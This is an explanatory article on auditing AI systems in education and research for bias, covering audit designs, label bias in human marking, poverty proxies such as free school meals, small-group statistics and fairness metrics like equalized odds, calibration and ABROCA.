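# Bias and fairness audits of AI systems in education and research

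## What is audited, and what counts as discrimination

A fairness audit of an AI system is a planned test of whether the system's outputs, or its errors, differ between groups of people, and by how much. In education and research, these systems mark essays, predict who will drop out, monitor exams, review papers and code research data. Baker and Hawn's review of the field, *Algorithmic Bias in Education* (2022), traces work on bias in educational testing back to the 1960s, and several of today's fairness measures have forerunners in that literature.

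A model may rank a student's university application. Once she has enrolled, a scoring program may mark her essays, a chatbot may comment on her drafts, and another model may use her attendance and logins to estimate how likely she is to leave. During an exam, monitoring software may flag her as a possible cheat because she looked away from the webcam. A researcher encounters fewer AI systems than a student does, but they affect her career. A journal may help review her paper with a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. If she studies people, she may also use an LLM to code her interviews, which means sorting each passage under a theme. Her interviewees are then the people who could be treated unequally.

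### From a person to a score

A model that predicts dropout is trained on the records of past students whose outcomes the university already knows. Each record holds inputs, such as missed assignments and earlier grades, and a label, which is the recorded outcome or human score that the model has to reproduce. Testers later check the model's outputs against these labels too. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels.

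In a toy version with a single input, *z* = −3 + 0.5 × (missed assignments), and the risk score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a formula that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A student with four missed assignments has *z* = −1 and a risk score of 0.27. A student with eight has *z* = 1 and a score of 0.73. Someone must choose a threshold, the score at which the university acts. At 0.5, only the student with eight missed assignments gets a flag, meaning a positive prediction, which here is the adverse one. At 0.25, both do. Where the threshold should lie depends on how many needless phone calls a tutor should make to avoid missing one student who is about to leave, which training does not determine.

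An LLM can produce a score without being trained on past students. The user describes the case in words, and the model computes how probable each possible continuation is and usually draws its answer from those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) instructed six LLMs to act as a school counselor with 15 years of experience. Each LLM received a short description of a student and a question with four options, and had to reply with a single letter. A program then converted the letter to a score from 1 to 4. On the question about college, 1 meant going straight into the workforce and 4 meant a good university. This procedure involves no label, but when an LLM marks essays, human marks can serve as one.

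An auditor can count errors once the model's flags and the students' outcomes are known. The invented figures below are for a dropout model at a university with two groups of 500 students each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, with a flag | 70 | 140 |
| Left, without a flag | 30 | 60 |
| Stayed, with a flag | 40 | 30 |
| Stayed, without a flag | 360 | 270 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Here the outcome is leaving, and the base rate is 20% in group A (100 of 500 students) and 40% in group B (200 of 500). A false positive is a student who stayed but was flagged. The false positive rate is the number of false positives as a share of all students who stayed, which is 10% in both groups (40 of 400 in A and 30 of 300 in B). A false negative is a student who left but was not flagged. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives as a share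 of all students who left, which is 30% in both groups.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers use the word "bias" loosely. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, read 189 papers on bias in AI from four leading computer science venues and found that 155 never defined it. Of those, 94 gave only a formula or metric and 61 gave only examples. In education the word covers at least three things, any of which can occur without the other two: treating a person differently because of their group, making larger errors for one group, and producing unequal results for groups.

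The table is an example of unequal results alone. The model behind it could be the toy formula above, which contains no information about group, and its error rates are the same for both groups. It flags 22% of group A and 34% of group B because more of group B leaves. Whether that is unfair depends on why students in group B leave twice as often and on what a flag leads to. The answer would be different if a flag led to an offer of tutoring rather than a refusal of funding.

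Now suppose the university wants the model to flag equal shares of both groups, and it flags 110 students in each. Group A's counts stay as they were. In group B, the 110 flagged students are 90 who leave and 20 who stay. The model now flags 22% of each group, but it misses 110 of the 200 students in group B who leave, a false negative rate of 55%, against 30% in group A. A model can make larger errors of this kind for one group even if it applies the same formula to everyone, because that group was rare in its training data. Baker and Hawn describe a study of graduation prediction with only 44 indigenous students in a sample of over 14,000, where the models' performance for those 44 was very unstable.

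Different treatment can also occur without different outcomes. For example, an LLM might take a tenth of a point off every essay with a certain surname on it, at a university that rounds marks to whole grades. If no essay is close enough to a grade boundary, the deduction changes no final grades. The treatment is still different, and in another batch of essays it could lower someone's grade.

Different treatment is harder to judge when it makes a model more accurate. Baker and Hawn give the example of a grade predictor that takes group membership as an input and subtracts five points for members of one group. If that group has had lower grades in the past, the subtraction improves the predictions, but it also extends the old disadvantage to students who have not yet taken the course. In a survey they cite, about half of the educational data mining papers that included demographic data used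 at least one demographic attribute as a predictor without using demographics to test the model.

Not every difference is wrong. Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that, for good reason, prioritizes older adults over younger ones for flu shots. Calling a difference discrimination therefore requires judging whether it is justified as well as measuring it, and the law has its own definitions for making that judgment. Baker and Hawn limit their review to cases where a model performs substantially better or worse for one group than for another, because published research in education had mostly looked at such cases. That is reasonable for a review, but it means their findings mainly concern errors.

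### The steps of an audit

Auditors begin by choosing which decision to audit and which groups to compare. A mistaken flag does different harm if it prompts a call from a tutor than if it opens a misconduct case, so auditing "the model" in general gives auditors little specific to test. The groups are usually based on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, gender or religion that the law or an institution's rules forbid as grounds for discrimination. Socioeconomic status, a family's position by income, education and occupation, often has no such protection. Records seldom include it directly, so auditors use a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for it. In the United States, the common proxy is eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches.

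Next, auditors need the system's outputs and a standard to compare them with. In a 2023 chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee say that detecting unequal performance takes two steps, obtaining data on students' identity and then checking how the model performs for each group. The check is fairly easy, but identity data are harder to get because privacy rules may forbid collecting them, and a school that did not ask for them at the start will struggle to do so later.

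The choice of what to measure depends on the harm each kind of error causes. Baker and colleagues give the example of a dropout model that is 20% worse at finding the at-risk students in a disadvantaged group, so many who need help will not get it. If the model is instead 20% worse in precision, the share of flagged students who really are at risk, many students in that group receive help they did not need, which at best wastes their time.

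A measured gap between groups may also be due to chance. In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) simulated a fair classifier, which had the same 10% chance of error for every person in every group. They then measured its bias 100 times in datasets of 1,000 people, ten of whom belonged to a minority. In their example, a false positive is a student wrongly predicted to complete a course. The gap in false positive rates between the ten and everybody else ran from −0.115 to 0.188 across the middle 90% of runs, so an auditor who ran the test once could have reported bias in either direction. The gap varied this much because the minority group was so small. With 30% of people in the positive class, only seven of the ten could produce a false positive, and a single extra error moved the group's rate by 14 percentage points.

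Groups this small do occur in practice. Choi and colleagues point to a published analysis with 831 white students and four Native American students. They recommend using at least two measures and reporting a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the gap. They are wary of relying on significance tests, and I think they are right.

 With a tiny group, a real gap can easily fail to reach significance, and readers then mistake missing evidence for a clean result.

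If the gap remains, auditors look for its cause, change something and test again. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) follows all these steps for knowledge tracing, the estimation of what a student knows from a record of answers, across four model architectures and two datasets. The most accurate architecture amplified the demographic bias. A check of the suspected mechanism held up in both directions, but two fixes applied during training did not change the bias. Retesting matters because plausible fixes can also make bias worse. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes research on student prediction in which oversampling minority groups, or building separate models, failed to reduce bias and could worsen it for certain groups.

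### Two designs

Most audits follow one of two designs. In one, a comparison with a standard, the auditor checks the system's outputs on real cases against actual outcomes or human marks, then compares the errors by group. This design shows how a system performs on the people it serves. But it depends on those outcomes or marks being sound, so if teachers marked one group too harshly, a model that copies their marks will look accurate. It also doesn't show what causes a difference in errors, because the groups' essays or records differ in many ways at once.

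An identity-swap test keeps the work the same and changes only the stated identity of its author. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of anti-Muslim bias in LLMs outside education, explains that if two prompts differ only by a single name, noun or item of dress, any difference in output can be attributed to that identity signal. Answers vary from run to run, so the auditor still needs enough of them to average out the noise. The test doesn't require a correct answer, which makes it convenient for LLMs, because users often ask them for advice that has no reference answer.

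The counseling study is a test of this kind. Adamczyk and colleagues wrote descriptions of students and filled the same blank with one of 14 labels, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male", or with "a student" as the control. For each label, they subtracted the average score under the control from the average score under the label. They collected 243,000 responses from six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Of 756 combinations of label, context and level of detail, 111 showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. When the description contained only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the control on graduation planning and affluent students scored 0.39 above it, a gap of almost one point on a four-point scale.

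Those figures are for a file with almost no information in it. Across all groups, the average size of the difference was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete ones that gave grades and attendance. The result of an identity-swap test therefore depends heavily on what else the auditor puts in the prompt, and effects should be smaller than the headline gap when a school supplies full records.

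A test that changes only the label and holds the text fixed also cannot detect a penalty for writing style, through which students reveal their background. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore varies the writing style instead of the label. A careful audit of a marking system would vary both and compare the system's marks with human marks.

### Which groups researchers have studied

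Studies of bias examine gender and race more often than socioeconomic status or religion. Baker and Hawn's review includes eleven studies on gender, ten on race or ethnicity and three on socioeconomic status. Nearly all of the work came from the United States, and they write that "Religious minorities have not been studied." In research on AI in general, Ghosh and Wilson count 151 of 189 papers on gender, 57 on race or ethnicity and 36 on religion. Religion's share looks even smaller in a much wider search. Carty, Fulda and Reade (2026), in *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied*, reviewed over 12,000 papers on bias in LLMs, and Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports a figure of 0.2% for a body of 12,000 papers, or about two dozen. Ghosh and Wilson's share is probably so much higher because they count every paper that examines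 religion alongside other attributes, while the 0.2% covers papers that focus on it. Socioeconomic status has begun to get more attention. It was the dominant pattern in the counseling study by Adamczyk and colleagues, which had no religion among its 14 labels.

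## How data collection produces unfair results

Researchers seldom study religion or income, partly because schools seldom record them. An institution's records also limit what a model can learn, so the model may treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) divide the development and use of a system into measurement (collecting the data), model learning, and action (using the predictions). They find some of the hardest fairness problems in measurement, although it looks like the simplest step.

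### Who is in the sample

Training minimizes error over the whole dataset, so a large group affects the model more than a small one. Suppose a university trains a dropout model on 900 men and 100 women, and missed assignments are a better warning sign for men than for women. One version of the model predicts correctly for 90% of the men and 60% of the women, or 870 people in total. Another predicts correctly for 85% of each group, or 850 people. Ordinary training favors the first version, and the university can't tell from its overall accuracy of 87% that it is much less accurate for women.

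Kizilcec and Lee report that dropout models trained on mostly male data predicted less accurately for women. They also report that software that estimates students' emotional states, such as boredom or frustration, worked best for students from the same kind of area (urban, suburban or rural) as those in its training data. The developers of one such program had used data mainly from urban students, although rural schools were later going to adopt it.

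### What the records leave out

An admissions model might use grades from Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes that only some US high schools offer. Students at schools without these courses have a gap in their records, and many of them live in low-income districts. Kizilcec and Lee add that the same input can predict success better for one group than for another. For example, the wording of an application essay may predict success less well when the applicant wrote it in a second language.

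Missing information can also make a model favor one gender even when the labels are sound. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) trained a model to predict the scores, from 4 to 20, that admissions officers had given 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. The model's inputs were embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) of the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts, and did not include a field for gender. They then used language models to rewrite each application once as a man's and once as a woman's. The model scored the female versions 0.64 points higher on average (±0.56).

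The officers' own scores showed no significant gender difference after the researchers adjusted for qualifications. The researchers suggest that the embeddings missed some qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a stand-in for them. They think the same may be true of Amazon's hiring tool, which penalized résumés containing words such as "women's". Most people blamed prejudice in the company's past hiring, but missing information about the candidates could have had the same effect. A gap in an identity-swap test therefore doesn't prove that the labels were biased.

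### Who supplied the label

In *Machines Imitating Humans*, Nesbitt and Quesen describe how testing programs build an automated essay scorer. Trained people first score hundreds or thousands of essays against a rubric, and two people score at least some of them to check how well human scorers agree. The testing program then trains the model on some of these essays and tests it on others. One common test is the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between average machine and human scores divided by the spread of the scores. A testing program might investigate any group for which this difference is above 0.10 or below -0.10.

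Like any comparison with human marks, this test cannot detect the markers' own bias. Suppose the essays of groups A and B both deserve 70 on average, but the markers give group A 70 and group B 67. A model that copies every mark has a standardized mean difference of zero for both groups, so it passes. A fairer model that gave group B the 70 it deserved would differ from the markers by three points. If the standard deviation of the scores is ten points, the fairer model would fail because its standardized mean difference for group B would be 0.3.

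Isley and colleagues measured the damage by corrupting labels on purpose. They treated the officers' scores as the truth, then added a random amount averaging *b* points to each man's score and subtracted such an amount from each woman's. When they trained models on the corrupted scores and repeated the identity swap, the gap in favor of the male version came close to the value their theory predicts:

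gap = −0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91

With sound labels, the gap was already −0.64. The corruption moves men and women apart by 2*b*, and the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man by 0.91. With *b* = 2.5, the gap is therefore 2 × 2.5 × 0.91 − 0.64, or about 3.9 points on a scale from 4 to 20. In a simulated admissions round that took the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because men with lower true scores replaced women with higher ones.

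Neutralizing names, pronouns and similar clues did not fully hide gender. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, a model could still tell which was which 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also compared the embedding model with one that used only criteria chosen with the admissions staff, such as coursework and work experience. The embedding model predicted the corrupted scores more accurately but the true scores less accurately, so an auditor who judged accuracy using only the corrupted scores would have preferred the worse model.

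### Experiments on human markers

The researchers chose the size of the bias in these simulations, but identity-swap tests can measure how biased real markers are. David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, describes one in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He asked 1,549 US teachers to rate a second grader's account of his weekend. In some copies the boy's brother was named Dashawn, which suggested a Black author, and in others he was named Connor, which suggested a white one. About 30% of the teachers who read the "Dashawn" version rated it at grade level or above, compared with 35% for the "Connor" version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points before rounding.

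The same teachers then rated the text again on a rubric that described each level, and the gap disappeared, with about 37% giving each version one of the top two ratings. The clearer criteria may explain this, but the rubric also had four levels instead of seven, and the teachers had already rated the text once. Quinn expected a larger gap among teachers with more negative racial attitudes but did not find one, so a school could not use an attitude test to identify biased markers.

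Experiments elsewhere differ in the size and even the direction of the bias. The meta-analysis *Bias in grading* (2016) combined 20 studies with 1,935 graders and found an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. It pooled race with other information about the student, such as poor earlier work or an unattractive appearance, so that figure is not an estimate of racial bias. Hanna and Linden's experiment in India, *Measuring Discrimination in Education*, put a randomly chosen caste on the cover of each exam. Teachers scored exams labeled as lower caste 0.03 to 0.09 standard deviations lower, and the penalty came from lower-caste teachers.

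In *Teacher Bias in Assessments by Student Ascribed Status*, Gil-Hernández, Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues (2024) had 1,717 trainee teachers in Spain grade an essay by a sixth grader. A Moroccan name raised the grade by 0.2 points, as did a sign of highbrow culture in the text, while the parents' social position made no difference. Both effects were small compared with the 2.8-point difference between a good essay and a bad one. But the trainees thought students with Moroccan names and working-class students were less likely to enter the academic track later.

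Kisfalusi, Hermann and Keller (2024) found that 413 primary school teachers showed no bias against Roma names when marking tests, but a small bias when recommending a high school track. A teacher's forecast may therefore be a riskier label than a mark for work the teacher has just read, because it leaves more room for stereotypes.

Evidence on religion is scarcer. In *Discrimination between Religious and Non-Religious Groups*, Lavy, Sand and Shayo (2021) analyzed over 3.5 million grades from Israeli school-leaving exams. Students scored about 0.01 standard deviations higher when they and the examiner were both religious or both secular. Such a small difference is reassuring for those exams, but nearly all the students were Jewish, and many of the examiners lived and worked alongside people from the other group. The result gives little indication of how examiners treat a religious minority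 they seldom meet.

### Comparing teachers with blind tests

Experiments use invented students, so researchers also compare teachers' ratings of real students with scores on tests marked by machines or by strangers who don't know who took them. Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that elementary school teachers in North Carolina rate Black students lower than white classmates with the same test scores.

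When teachers rate one group above another with the same test scores, luck in the scores can make the teachers look more biased than they are. Suppose the true averages are 70 in group A and 60 in group B, and luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in test scores within each group. Among students who score 65, those in group A have on average been unlucky and those in group B lucky, so their true levels average 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 70 = 66 and 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 60 = 64. A teacher who rated every student at their true level would rate the group A students two points higher on average and look biased. Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, attribute 35 to 43% of the apparent bias against poorer students in Dutch track recommendations to error in the tests.

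The correction can reverse a result. Zhu (2024), in *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers’ Evaluations of Student Achievement*, applied it to US data and found that teachers rated Black students higher than white students with the same achievement. Zhu suggests that either teachers inflate those ratings or the tests are biased against Black students.

In *Discrimination in Grading?*, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) measured the gap between minority and majority students in both school grades and anonymously marked tests, using data on more than 80,000 German students in each subject. This avoided matching students on a noisy score. The gap was smaller in school grades than in the tests, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in math. About half of the difference arose because minority students were more often in classes or schools with lenient grading. Grades in Germany also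 count oral participation, which the tests do not measure, so grades and tests may reward somewhat different skills.

Because these results are so mixed, it is safer for an auditor to test the human markers whose scores trained the model than to assume that marks are too low for a disadvantaged group or apply a standard correction.

### A better standard

The Israeli exams have several features of a good standard. A computer assigns each exam booklet at random to two examiners, who see an ID number and a school code but no name. The national exam grade is the average of their two scores, but if the scores differ by more than a set amount, a senior examiner decides. The blinding is imperfect, though. Lavy and colleagues knew that examiners could tell religious students from secular ones because most religious Jews write a short Aramaic abbreviation at the top of every document.

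Using several markers reduces the effect of one harsh or careless marker, but it does not remove a bias that the markers share. If two markers each take off three points because of the same bias, their scores agree, so no senior examiner steps in, and the average is three points too low. Hiding the student's identity does more to reduce a shared bias, as long as the work does not reveal who wrote it.

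A later outcome, such as the grade in the next course, does not depend on the first marker's opinion, but it can have its own bias. Kizilcec and Lee point out that college grades also reflect unequal access to learning resources and the prejudices of later graders, so an auditor is better off checking a model against more than one standard.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Later outcomes are also missing for everyone an institution turned away. Isley and colleagues note that an employer can usually see success only among the people it hired. Researchers call such outcomes "selective labels" because an earlier selection determines who has a label.

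Suppose a university used to admit applicants from group A with a test score of 60 but required 80 from group B. It then trains a model on its admitted students to flag applicants who are likely to fail. Of 50 admitted students from group B, 45 graduated, and the model wrongly flags two of those graduates, a false positive rate of about 4%, which looks excellent.

The university also rejected 200 applicants from group B with scores between 60 and 79, of whom 140 would have graduated. If the model flags all 200, its real false positive rate in group B is 142 out of 185, or 77%. The university cannot calculate this rate from its records, since none of those 140 people enrolled. It could learn more by following rejected applicants who studied elsewhere, or by admitting a few borderline applicants by lottery.

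### Decisions that create new data

A model's predictions can also change the data that later models learn from. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of instructors who expect less of flagged students and treat them in ways that lower their performance. The next model then learns from those poor results.

A feedback loop can also arise when nobody's behavior changes. Suppose a university can investigate 100 students a year for cheating on exams, and 5% of students cheat in each of two equally large groups. In the first year, it investigates 60 students from group B and 40 from group A, chosen at random within each group. On average, it catches three cheats in B and two in A. Because the records show more cheating in B, the university moves ten investigations from A to B the next year, and the averages become 3.5 and 1.5. If it moves ten more each year, all 100 investigations fall on group B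 by the fifth year, and the university records no new cheating in group A.

A model trained on the recorded cases would learn that group B cheats more. The university could have noticed the mistake in the first year by dividing each group's cases by its investigations, since three in 60 and two in 40 are both 5%. But it can do this only if it also records the students it investigated and cleared.

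### Free school meals as a measure of poverty

Eligibility for free meals is the usual proxy for poverty in schools, but the group of pupils it covers can change. In England, 26.5% of pupils were eligible in January 2026, up from 15.4% in 2018–19. Julius (2026) explains in *It's time to start planning for changes to FSM eligibility* that the increase came largely from a temporary rule that let pupils stay eligible until they left school, even if their family's income rose. An audit comparing eligible pupils in the two years would therefore compare different kinds of families.

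That rule ended in September 2026, when eligibility also widened to all households on Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit for working-age people. Only households earning £7,400 a year or less count as "targeted", the category that brings schools extra funding. Julius expects the old rule to affect comparisons between years until 2032–33.

Free school meal status also misses many poor children. The Education Policy Institute's *Registration for Free School Meals (FSM)* (2025) uses a survey that followed British children as they grew up, and finds that most of those living in poverty at ages five, seven and 14 were not entitled to register. In an earlier review for the same institute, Campbell and Cooper report that entitled families register more often in poorer areas, and more often in some ethnic groups than in others. A difference between two ethnic groups of pupils recorded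 as poor may therefore partly reflect which families registered. The Catholic Herald (2026) quotes researchers who say the figures are also a misleading guide to how well-off families at Catholic schools are.

In the United States, 44 states use school lunch enrollment to identify low-income students, but many families above the income limit are enrolled. According to Education Next's *A Poor Poverty Measure*, enrollment in Missouri is about 40 to 50% higher than the income rules imply. Domina, a researcher, told K-12 Dive by email that many students from very poor families are also missing from the program.

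### Broad categories and guessed identities

Racial and ethnic categories can hide differences even when the records are accurate. Bredtmann and colleagues count a student as a minority if the student or at least one parent was born outside Germany, which puts the child of an Austrian surgeon in the same group as a Syrian refugee. They cite research from England and the United States in which teachers underrated Black students but overrated some other ethnic groups. If a scoring model gives 60 students in a category two points too many and the other 40 three points too few, its average error for the category is zero.

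When there is no record of which group a person belongs to, auditors may have to guess. Lavy and colleagues classified students as religious or secular by the type of school they attended, and examiners by the schools their children attended. A journal auditing its peer review usually has an author's name and employer but no record of religion or income, so it may try to infer religion or ethnicity from the name. Schools may be tempted to use postcodes as a stand-in for income.

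Guessing people's group membership in this way usually makes a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model gives members of a group scores that are four points too low. If the people the auditor misclassifies fare like the rest of their true group, the measured gap is four points multiplied by the difference between the share of true members among people labeled as members and the share among everyone else. The shares below are invented.

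| Stand-in | True members among those labeled as members | True members among the rest | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free school meals, for poverty | 75% | 20% | 2.2 points |
| Name, for religion | 64% | 2% | 2.5 points |
| Living in a poor postcode, for poverty | 40% | 10% | 1.2 points |

Names can also distort an audit because markers may react to them. If a marker is prejudiced against Muslims, an Arab Christian with a typically Muslim name may lose points, while a Muslim convert named Peter does not. An auditor studying how markers respond to perceived religion can reasonably group people by name, but that grouping would be misleading in an audit of how accurately a model predicts dropout among Muslims.

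### Combined groups

A system may treat girls and Muslims each fairly on average but still fail low-income Muslim girls. Testing for this requires far more data than testing each attribute separately. Take a school of 1,200 pupils in which half are girls, 26.5% are eligible for free school meals and 8% are Muslim. If these attributes are unrelated, the school has about 13 low-income Muslim girls. If 10% of pupils drop out, one of the 13 probably will, and the false negative rate of a model that predicts dropout can then only be 0% or 100% for this group. To observe 50 such dropouts, an auditor would need records for about 47,000 pupils.

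Statistical methods can show how uncertain the results for such small groups are, but they cannot supply the missing cases. Nesbitt and Quesen recommend collecting extra papers from small groups when a program tests a scoring model. Identity-swap tests avoid the shortage because the researcher invents the students. Gil-Hernández and colleagues, for example, created 128 profiles that combined gender, origin, social background and ability. But invented students have no real outcomes, so these tests cannot show how often a model is wrong about actual low-income Muslim girls.

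### Whether to collect sensitive data

The main argument for recording religion, ethnicity and income is that a model can detect them even when they are left out. In the admissions study, the model recovered gender from applications after the researchers had tried to hide it. If the university has no record of gender, the model can still treat men and women differently, but an auditor cannot compare their results. The data can be collected for an audit without being used in the model.

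Families may have good reasons not to answer demographic questions. The Education Policy Institute recommends reducing fears that claiming free school meals could affect a family's immigration or asylum status, and a question about religion could worry the same parents. If the most anxious families leave it blank, the audit misses some of the people it is meant to protect. The privacy risk is greatest for small groups. If a published table covers 13 girls, for example, classmates or staff could easily identify one of them. Teachers who see the records may also lower their expectations of some students. Privacy law limits what institutions may collect.

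Keeping the data away from teachers and developers would answer some of these objections. England's National Pupil Database already does this in part. It holds records without pupils' names, and accredited researchers analyze them mainly inside a secure government service. AI audits could use a similar arrangement to link a system's outputs to voluntary answers about religion and income, and release results only for groups large enough to protect their members' privacy. The smallest groups would still go untested unless several schools pooled their records.

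## How unfairness is measured

After linking a system's outputs to students' groups, an auditor has to decide what to compare. For a yes/no decision, such as whether to flag a student as likely to drop out, there are six common measures, and one model can pass some and fail others. The hypothetical model below gives each student one of four risk scores, and the university flags everyone who scores above 0.5.

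| Risk score | Flag | Students in group A | Of whom left | Students in group B | Of whom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 700 | 35 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.3 | No | 150 | 45 | 500 | 150 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 50 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 100 | 90 | 200 | 180 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 400 |

The next table applies all six measures to these students. P(flag given stayed) is the share of students flagged among those who stayed.

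| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(flag) | 150/1,000 = 15% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Equal false positive rates | P(flag given stayed) | 30/800 = 3.75% | 60/600 = 10% |
| Equal false negative rates | P(no flag given left) | 80/200 = 40% | 160/400 = 40% |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | 3.75% and 40% | 10% and 40% |
| Predictive parity | P(left given flag) | 120/150 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
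| Calibration within groups | P(left given score *s*) = *s*, for every *s* | Holds | Holds |

Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group, and this model fails. The measure doesn't take into account whether the flags are right, so the university could pass by flagging the 150 students in group A with the highest scores and 150 students drawn at random from group B. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, consider this kind of measure too strict for tests, because forcing equal scores on groups that really differ in skill is unfair to the more skilled group. But an auditor can still use demographic parity when the labels are suspect, because it is calculated without them.

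The false positive rate is the chance that a student who is going to stay will be flagged needlessly. In group B it is 10%, almost three times the rate in group A. This rate matters most when a flag does harm, as in a cheating case, but it doesn't count the students the model missed. The false negative rate covers those students but not the needless flags, and it matters most when a flag brings help.

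Many papers instead report the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false negative rate, and call it "equal opportunity" when this rate is the same in every group. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) applies this to essays by counting a high mark as the positive result, so students who deserve a high mark must be equally likely to get one in every group. Readers need to check which result a study counts as positive, because reversing it swaps the false positive and false negative rates.

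Equalized odds requires false positive and false negative rates to match across groups, so this model fails because its false positive rates differ. Passing doesn't show that a model predicts well, though. A coin toss satisfies equalized odds because its error rates are 50% in every group.

Predictive parity compares how far a tutor can trust a flag in each group. Here 80% of flagged students in each group leave, so the tutor can treat all flags alike. But this measure doesn't show that students who stay are flagged far more often in group B.

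A risk score is calibrated within groups if a score of 0.3, for example, means a 30% risk in every group. Unlike predictive parity, calibration is checked separately at each score. If all the flagged students in one group scored 0.6 and all those in the other scored 0.9, the scores could be perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet 60% of the flags would be right in the first group and 90% in the second. A calibrated score can also be useless. A model that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.2 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4 would be calibrated if those were the groups' actual rates, but its scores would depend only on a student's group.

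The model passes three measures but fails on false positives because twice as many students leave in group B. The next section gives the proof.

### ROC curves and ABROCA

If the university lowered its threshold to 0.25, the false positive rate would be 17% in group A and 68% in group B, and the false negative rates would no longer match (17.5% and 2.5%, respectively). Predictive parity would fail too. Only calibration would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

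A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Group A's curve starts at (0, 0), where the university flags nobody. It passes through (0.04, 0.60) at a threshold of 0.5 and (0.17, 0.83) at 0.25, and ends at (1, 1), where the university flags everyone. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen student who left has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who stayed, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the AUC is 0.868 for group A and 0.815 for group B.

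Subtracting one AUC from the other can hide part of the gap, because the curves may cross. Group A's curve is the higher one up to a false positive rate of about 0.59, and group B's is higher after that, so the two differences partly cancel. Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed a measure in 2019 that prevents this. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, adds up the whole area between the curves, whichever is on top:

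ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(*x*) − ROC_B(*x*)| d*x*, for *x* from 0 to 1

It comes to 0.071 here, while the AUCs differ by 0.053.

ABROCA does not show which group fares worse, and it counts gaps at thresholds the university will never use. It also depends only on how a model ranks students within each group. If the model halved every risk score in group B, the group's ROC curve and ABROCA would not change, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody in group B.

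### Measures for marks

A mark can be wrong by a little or a lot, and in either direction. Audits of scoring systems therefore start from the error *S* − *H*, where *S* is the system's mark and *H* is the human one. In these terms, the standardized mean difference described earlier is

SMD = (mean of *S* − mean of *H*) / standard deviation

The divisor is either the standard deviation of the human marks or a pooled standard deviation for the human and automated marks. The limit of 0.10 for each group comes from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012 at ETS, the testing organization behind the GRE and TOEFL. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives the limit for all test-takers together as 0.15. Johnson and McCaffrey write that in their experience this standardized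 difference is the most common fairness check on automated scores.

Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity, converting the human and machine marks to z-scores (distances from the overall average, in standard deviations) before subtracting. If a machine adds two marks to everybody's essay, the version without z-scores shows a gap for every group and the z-score version shows none. An auditor comparing two studies has to know which version each study used.

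*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) proposes three measures that separate questions the standardized mean difference combines. All three use regression and report R², the share of the variation in errors that a set of variables explains. A value of 0 means that group membership explains none of that variation.

| Measure | Calculation | Question |
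|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy | R² from predicting (*S* − *H*)² from group | Are the errors equally large in every group? |
| Overall score difference | R² from predicting *S* − *H* from group | Does the system mark some groups higher or lower than humans do? |
| Conditional score difference | R² from predicting *S* − *H* from *H* and group, minus R² from *H* alone | Do people with the same human mark get different machine marks in different groups? |

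Overall score accuracy cannot show the direction of errors, because squaring them removes the sign. A system can therefore pass this measure even if it marks one group two points too high and another two points too low. The overall score difference detects that problem but can miss unfairness in a much cruder system. Loukina and colleagues built a deliberately unfair scorer for a spoken English test. The scorer used only the country a person came from and the country where they took the test. It gave each group roughly the right average, so the overall score difference was small, with native language explaining 0.2% of the variation in errors. The conditional score difference was 0.207, because the scorer gave strong and weak speakers from the same country the same mark.

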